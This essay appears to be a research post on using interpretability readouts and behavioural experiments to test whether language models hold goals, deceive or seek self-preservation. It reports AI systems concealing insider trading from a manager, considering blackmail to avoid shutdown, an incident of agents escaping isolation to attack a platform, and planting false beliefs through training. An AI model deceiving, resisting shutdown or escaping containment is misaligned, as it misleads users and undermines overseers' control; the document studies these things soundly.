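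The software bug is the hardest case because a model that adds an invented bug has to represent it as invented, whether it plans to pass it off as real or admit what it did. One test would be to have a user openly ask for a fake bug, perhaps for a training exercise. If "fake" appeared just as strongly then, it would reflect only that the bug was invented and would not be evidence of deceit.

In all three cases, the people interpreting the word had also read the transcript. Researchers could test how much the readout contributes by showing people only the word lists and asking which situation each came from.

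### Considering, rejecting and intending

The lens also shows concepts that the model has only been asked to imagine. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a JavaScript function and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. They ran similar tests on verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters, with 24 texts for each property. The instruction typically raised the property's name in the readout by several standard deviations.

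A second measurement used a linear probe for the property, with the part of the probe's direction that lay in the J-space removed. Texts that really had the property shifted the probe's reading by three to six standard deviations, but the instruction to imagine the property shifted it by at most about one. So "python" can rise in the readout while the rest of the hidden state still represents the code as JavaScript.

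Opposite instructions can produce the same word. In the copying test, the concept reached the top five in nearly every trial, whether the model was told to think about it or to avoid thinking about it. Neighbouring words can hint at the model's attitude. For example, "damn" appeared only when the concept was forbidden. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that words such as "fake", "dangerous" and "hidden" might work as tags on other information in the hidden state, but the lens can't show what a tag is attached to.

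A model may need a concept to avoid it. In the experiment on avoiding the word "France", removing the direction for "France" from the early workspace layers made the model fail much more often, while removing the direction for a different country had a much smaller effect. Likewise, the model in the blackmail scenario may have needed the concepts "leverage" and "murder" to recognise what it should refuse.

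Weakening the concept "leverage" could help distinguish between these explanations. Threats should become rarer if the concept is part of an intention to coerce, but could become more common if the model uses it to recognise and refuse coercion. Gurnee and colleagues removed words about tests in this scenario, but they describe no experiment that removed the words about coercion.

### Whose aim it is

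To continue a crime novel, a model has to represent what the murderer is planning. The plan belongs to a character, and the model would represent it even if nothing in the model aimed at murder. In a chat, an aim represented in the hidden states could belong to the user, to someone the user mentions, or to the Assistant, the character that post-training teaches the model to play. People also ask whether the underlying network has aims apart from those of any character.

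A model may use the same direction for an aim whether the aim belongs to the user, a third person or the Assistant. Gurnee and colleagues cite research by Sofroniew and colleagues that found this for emotions. If it is also true of aims, we can't tell from "survival" in a readout who is trying to survive. An aim can also come from the prompt. In one version of the blackmail scenario, the model played an email assistant with a stated goal, which the company's new leadership was undermining.

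Post-training seems to give the Assistant's viewpoint a larger place in the J-space, so a word there is more likely to reflect the Assistant's own reaction. Butlin and colleagues say the findings might make us more inclined to think that models have relatively advanced forms of agency. A model that compares options in its J-space could be weighing them against its goals or principles. If so, readouts would be a good place to look for its aims. But an auditor would still have to work out whether each word belongs to the Assistant or to someone the Assistant is thinking about.

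### Testing what causes a deceptive answer

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) applies similar distinctions to experiments on deception. Its first example is a system that flips two coins. One determines whether the system announces that it will trade on inside information, and the other determines whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces the trade and doesn't admit it to the user. The second coin doesn't depend on the first, and no part of the system produces silence because of its effect on the user, even though the result looks like deceit.

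He describes four mistakes that researchers can make when they study deception:

- *Deferred commitment* is treating a model's later report of a choice as proof that it had already made the choice.
- *Selection misattribution* is assuming that the model preferred an answer because random sampling happened to pick it.
- *Utility misattribution* is treating a preference for a false answer as deceit without checking whether the benefit of misleading someone contributed to it.
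- *Emergence misattribution* is assuming that the model developed a deceptive strategy independently when the strategy came from the prompt or the training data.

In a guessing game, a researcher told two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so the hidden states were also the same, and no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. The models' later answers were spread over the ten options. When the prompt stated the secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability.

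The lens could help with this problem because a researcher can take a reading before anyone asks about the choice. Before Claude began its reply, Gurnee and colleagues' readouts often showed the item it would name.

To study sampling, Shkolnikov asked the models factual questions about a log they had just seen. His sampling rule allowed the false answer in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one answer in five was false, and a false answer could be sampled even when the model had given the true one a higher score.

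The next experiments used a simulated trading system called Alpha, which trades on a tip about a merger. Its manager, Amy, then asks whether it had information that wasn't public. The preference for concealing the tip was higher when Amy didn't already know about it than when she did, by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. This is good evidence that the possibility of misleading Amy affected the answer. But the size of the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question. With positive phrasing, it was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen, while with negative phrasing it was only 8 and 1.

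Shkolnikov then gave Alpha the objective of maximising quarterly returns. He also varied whether concealing the tip would preserve the gains or forfeit them. A model that pursued this objective should conceal more when that saves money and less when it costs money. The table shows how many percentage points the objective added to the preference for concealment, with positively phrased questions:

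| | concealment preserves the gains | concealment forfeits the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +12 | +3 |
| Qwen | +9 | +4 |

The profit-maximising character concealed more even when concealment worked against its stated aim. The models may have learned to associate profit-driven traders with secrecy, and so may have written Alpha as secretive. If a lens had shown "profit" in this experiment, an auditor might have concluded that the model was trying to make money, although its choices didn't consistently serve that goal.

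Shkolnikov calls the comparison exploratory because his checks on whether the models understood the payoffs fell below his standard. The smaller increase in the right-hand column could also mean the models took some account of the money.

He then told the models that Alpha's gains were fictional and that he would score their own performance separately. The model's own score changed its preference by about 6 percentage points in Gemma and 11 in Qwen, while Alpha's gains changed it by 1 and 3 points. This comparison is exploratory too, and the two kinds of reward weren't equally large. The prompt supplied both objectives, so the result doesn't show that either belonged to the model.

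Finally, he compared giving Alpha only a motive to conceal the tip with giving it both a motive and a tactic. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by another 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. The models therefore didn't readily arrive at the tactic from the motive alone.

Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment he knows of shows a model deceiving in pursuit of an objective of its own. Requiring the objective to be the model's own is a very demanding standard, because everything a model does comes from its training and its prompt. People get many of their aims from their upbringing, and we still call those aims theirs. For safety, where a state came from matters less than whether it keeps directing the model's choices towards an outcome. The experiment with reversed payoffs is useful because it tests whether a state does this.

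*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* also tests whether models lie because lying works, by varying how much a simulated customer trusted the company's agent. In the eleven models that lied most often under an incentive, the share of lies that succeeded rose from about 18% with distrustful customers to 58% with trusting ones. Yet across all eighteen models, the rate of lying stayed at 24% to 25%. The models may have given little weight to whether a lie would succeed. But they couldn't see the customer's trust level directly, so they may have lacked the information to predict when a lie was likely to work.

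### Passing thoughts and lasting aims

A model computes new hidden states for each text. Only its weights carry over from one conversation to the next, unless the surrounding software also stores some text for it. A lasting goal would therefore have to be a tendency in the weights to produce certain states and choices across many different texts, which a single readout can't show.

A word that keeps appearing across unrelated prompts is better evidence of a goal than a word that appears in only one. "Reward" and "bias" kept appearing this way in the model with a planted objective, but so did "assistant" and "bot", and neither is a goal. A goal can also be absent from the hidden states when it isn't relevant, just as someone who wants to become a doctor doesn't think about medicine all day.

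The software around a model can make an aim look more persistent than it is. Shkolnikov discusses the 2026 incident in which AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He points out that the prompt supplied the objective, and that a program kept calling the models and returning the results of their actions until it reached a stopping condition. He considers the incident strong evidence of dangerous capabilities, but not of malicious aims. This seems right about lasting aims, though the agents still did serious harm while pursuing the objective they were given.

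### Choosing the words after seeing the readouts

A long transcript contains so many readouts that some alarming words will probably appear by chance. An auditor who reads the top 25 words at 50 layers for each of 1,000 positions sees 1.25 million entries. Even if only one entry in 100,000 is an alarming word unrelated to the model's plans, the auditor would find about 12 of them and could easily connect some of them to whatever the model did next.

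The false positives Nanda expects would come partly from errors in the lens and partly from people misinterpreting what it shows. The risk is greatest when someone searches for words that fit behaviour they already know about. It is smaller when researchers choose a list from the readouts and then intervene, as with the 28 words about tests in the blackmail scenario. Picking words that sound right doesn't guarantee that removing them will change the model's behaviour. However, choosing the words from the same prompts used to test the intervention can exaggerate how well the effect would carry over to new prompts.

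Researchers can avoid this by choosing the words on one set of scenarios and testing them on another. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* took a step in this direction by drawing one of its word lists from Gurnee and colleagues and fixing the layers without using its own labels.

### Why behaviour alone can't determine preferences

One might hope to avoid these problems by ignoring the hidden states and working out what a model wants from what it does. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that this can't work without further assumptions. They describe an agent with two parts. A reward function R gives a value to each outcome, and a planner p turns the reward function into a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions:

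π = p(R)

We can observe only the policy, and many combinations of planner and reward function produce the same one. Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee. At least three explanations fit every choice they make. They may value tea at 2 and coffee at 1, and choose the option they value more. They may value tea at −2 and coffee at −1, and choose the option they value less. Or they may value both at 0 and choose tea out of habit.

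Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior isn't enough to infer its preferences. Reversing both the values and the planner produces the same behavior and barely lengthens the description. A planner that ignores the values and just follows the observed policy is also about as simple as any explanation can be. So to infer preferences, we have to assume something about how the agent plans, for example that it is usually good at getting what it wants.

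Access to the hidden states removes part of the problem. Inside a model, a fixed habit should look different from a computation that predicts outcomes and compares them, and interventions can show which of the two the model uses. But someone still has to decide which part of the computation counts as a preference. Engineers can write the same program to maximise a reward or minimise a penalty, and we can't tell from the code that either description is the real one.

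In the blackmail scenario, the model may have wanted to survive but followed a trained rule against blackmail. Or it may have wanted to behave well and represented survival only because the emails were about a shutdown. Both explanations fit a readout that contains "survival", followed by a refusal. A situation where the model could prevent the shutdown honestly, such as by asking the company to reconsider, would help distinguish them, because a model that wants to survive should take that chance. This test works only if the model notices the chance and is competent enough to take it.

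### Whether standards for beliefs also work for goals

Philosophers have examined a related question about beliefs. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), ask when we should count something inside a language model as a representation of what it believes. They propose four standards, most of which have a reasonable counterpart for goals:

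| standard | for a belief | possible counterpart for a goal |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy | it is mostly correct about things we expect the model to know | none, because a goal isn't true or false |
| coherence | if it treats a statement as true, it treats the opposite as false | if the model prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C |
| uniformity | it works the same way across subjects | it guides choices in different kinds of situation |
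| use | the model's output depends on it | the model's choices depend on it |

Accuracy is the most serious gap. Researchers can test a supposed belief representation on statements they know to be true or false, but they have no comparable set of known answers about what a model wants. A model organism comes close to providing them, since its developers know what they trained it to do. For an ordinary model, the best substitute may be to check whether the supposed goal predicts what the model chooses when it can achieve that goal.

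The forced-choice experiment shows why it matters whether a model uses a concept it represents. The word "BUT" suggested that Sonnet 4.5 still represented the conflict with its preference, yet the model usually argued for the option it didn't prefer. Its preference didn't control its behaviour there, though it might in other situations.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would have objected to the search for a goal inside the model. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argued that we often predict a system best by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, then expect it to act rationally on those beliefs and desires. For example, a chess player can predict that a computer opponent will protect its queen without knowing anything about its program. According to Dennett, if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and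 in enough detail, the system really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to discover.

On this view, a readout is neither necessary nor sufficient for a goal, but it is useful if it helps us predict what the model will do. The view also makes it easier to decide whose aim we are talking about. If we can predict the model's choices across many conversations by treating the Assistant as an agent, the Assistant has aims in Dennett's sense, even if treating the network itself as an agent doesn't improve our predictions.

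Failed predictions can also be evidence against a goal. If Alpha were a profit maximiser, the stated objective should have made it conceal less when concealment cost money. That prediction was wrong if Shkolnikov's tentative result is correct. Likewise, a prediction of blackmail based on "leverage" and "threatening" would have been wrong in every unaltered run.

Many philosophers think that successful prediction isn't enough to establish a goal. In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It would be as predictable as an intelligent speaker, but it seems wrong to say that it understands or wants anything. People who share this intuition need evidence about a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Anyone who agrees with Dennett can also use this evidence, because knowing how a model makes its choices should help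 predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations.

### What a missing word shows

An auditor who finds no suspicious words has some evidence that a model has no harmful aim, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the lens would detect such an aim. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a harmful aim, and suspicious words appear in 5% of cases without one. If the lens detects 95% of harmful aims, finding no suspicious words lowers the chance from 10% to about 0.6%. If it detects only 60%, the chance falls to about 4.5%.

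Nobody knows how often Jacobian methods detect natural plans. A well-practised behaviour may bypass the J-space, and some plans have no one-word name. A model may also store information in a form that it can't report. Bogdan and Lindsey, cited by Gurnee and colleagues, found that a model can store facts about a person or thing in different formats, depending on whether the text is currently about that person or thing. The model could use only one of these formats to answer explicit questions about those facts.

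*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* is a careful attempt to draw a conclusion from the absence of certain words. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on invented documents about roughly ten thousand false facts, putting the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt before each document. They wanted the model to treat any new fact placed there as something it already knew. On simple questions, the share of answers that relied on a new false fact without mentioning its source rose from 9% to 86%.

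In the lens's readouts, words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" were much more common when the original model processed a false fact than when it had no fact in its prompt. In the trained model, false facts in the marked section produced no more of these words than true facts did. The original model's result serves as a control, since it shows that the lens can detect when a model rejects a false statement, at least in some cases.

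The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers fitted the lens only to the original model, so it may be less accurate for the trained one. The original model also didn't usually accept the false facts, so the researchers had it read answers that the trained model had written. A model might represent "false" more strongly when it reads someone else's false claims than when it writes its own answer.

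The model's behaviour also suggests that it didn't hold these beliefs very firmly. When users challenged its answers, it gave up the false facts more often than models trained separately on each fact. The missing words are therefore reasonable evidence that the model wasn't rejecting the facts as it answered, but they aren't evidence that it believed them as firmly as other things it had learned.

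In a later stage, the researchers rewarded the model for using a fact without mentioning the prompt. They warn that their behavioural measure of belief is harder to trust as a result, because they had trained the model to do well on it. Training that targets a readout could weaken the readout's link to behaviour in the same way.

### What would support a claim about a goal

A defender of the lens can reply that these objections ask for too much. Nobody can directly observe the desires of people or animals either. We infer that a rat is looking for food from the fact that it takes another route when we block its path and stops looking once it has eaten enough. We have ordinary causal evidence of a goal in a model if a readout identifies a concept, changing that concept redirects the model's behaviour, and the supposed goal correctly predicts what the model will do next. Rejecting this evidence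 would mean rejecting most claims about goals in other systems too.

This reply is convincing, but it requires all three kinds of evidence about the same goal. In the blackmail scenario, Gurnee and colleagues had a readout and an intervention, but they didn't test predictions in new situations. In the models with planted aims, they had readouts but reported no intervention. Arghal and colleagues tested whether a model kept pursuing a goal square when they changed the grid, but they had given the model that goal in the prompt.

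To test whether Sonnet 4.5 has a lasting aim to avoid being shut down, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. *Fix the words in advance.* They would choose words such as "survival" and "preservation" using one set of scenarios. They would also decide which layers to read and what counts as a strong signal before looking at any others.
2. *Use matched controls.* They would run the same emails with a different computer system facing the shutdown. If the words appeared just as strongly, they would probably reflect the topic. For interventions, the researchers would also remove equally active directions that have nothing to do with survival. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* is a good example of such controls in a behavioural study. It includes 48 cases where refusing the customer is correct, and a version of every case without an incentive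 to lie.
3. *Intervene in new situations.* The model would need several quite different ways to avoid the shutdown, such as delaying a meeting, copying its own files or making an honest case to the company. Weakening the survival words should make all of these less common without making the model worse at similar tasks. In another version, blackmail would bring the shutdown forward. A model that wanted to survive should then avoid blackmail for that reason too.
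4. *Predict choices that nobody has seen.* Before running a fresh set of scenarios, the researchers would write down what the model should do if it has this aim. They would compare these predictions with those of people who had seen only the prompts. If the readouts didn't improve the predictions, the words might simply describe what the model had been reading.
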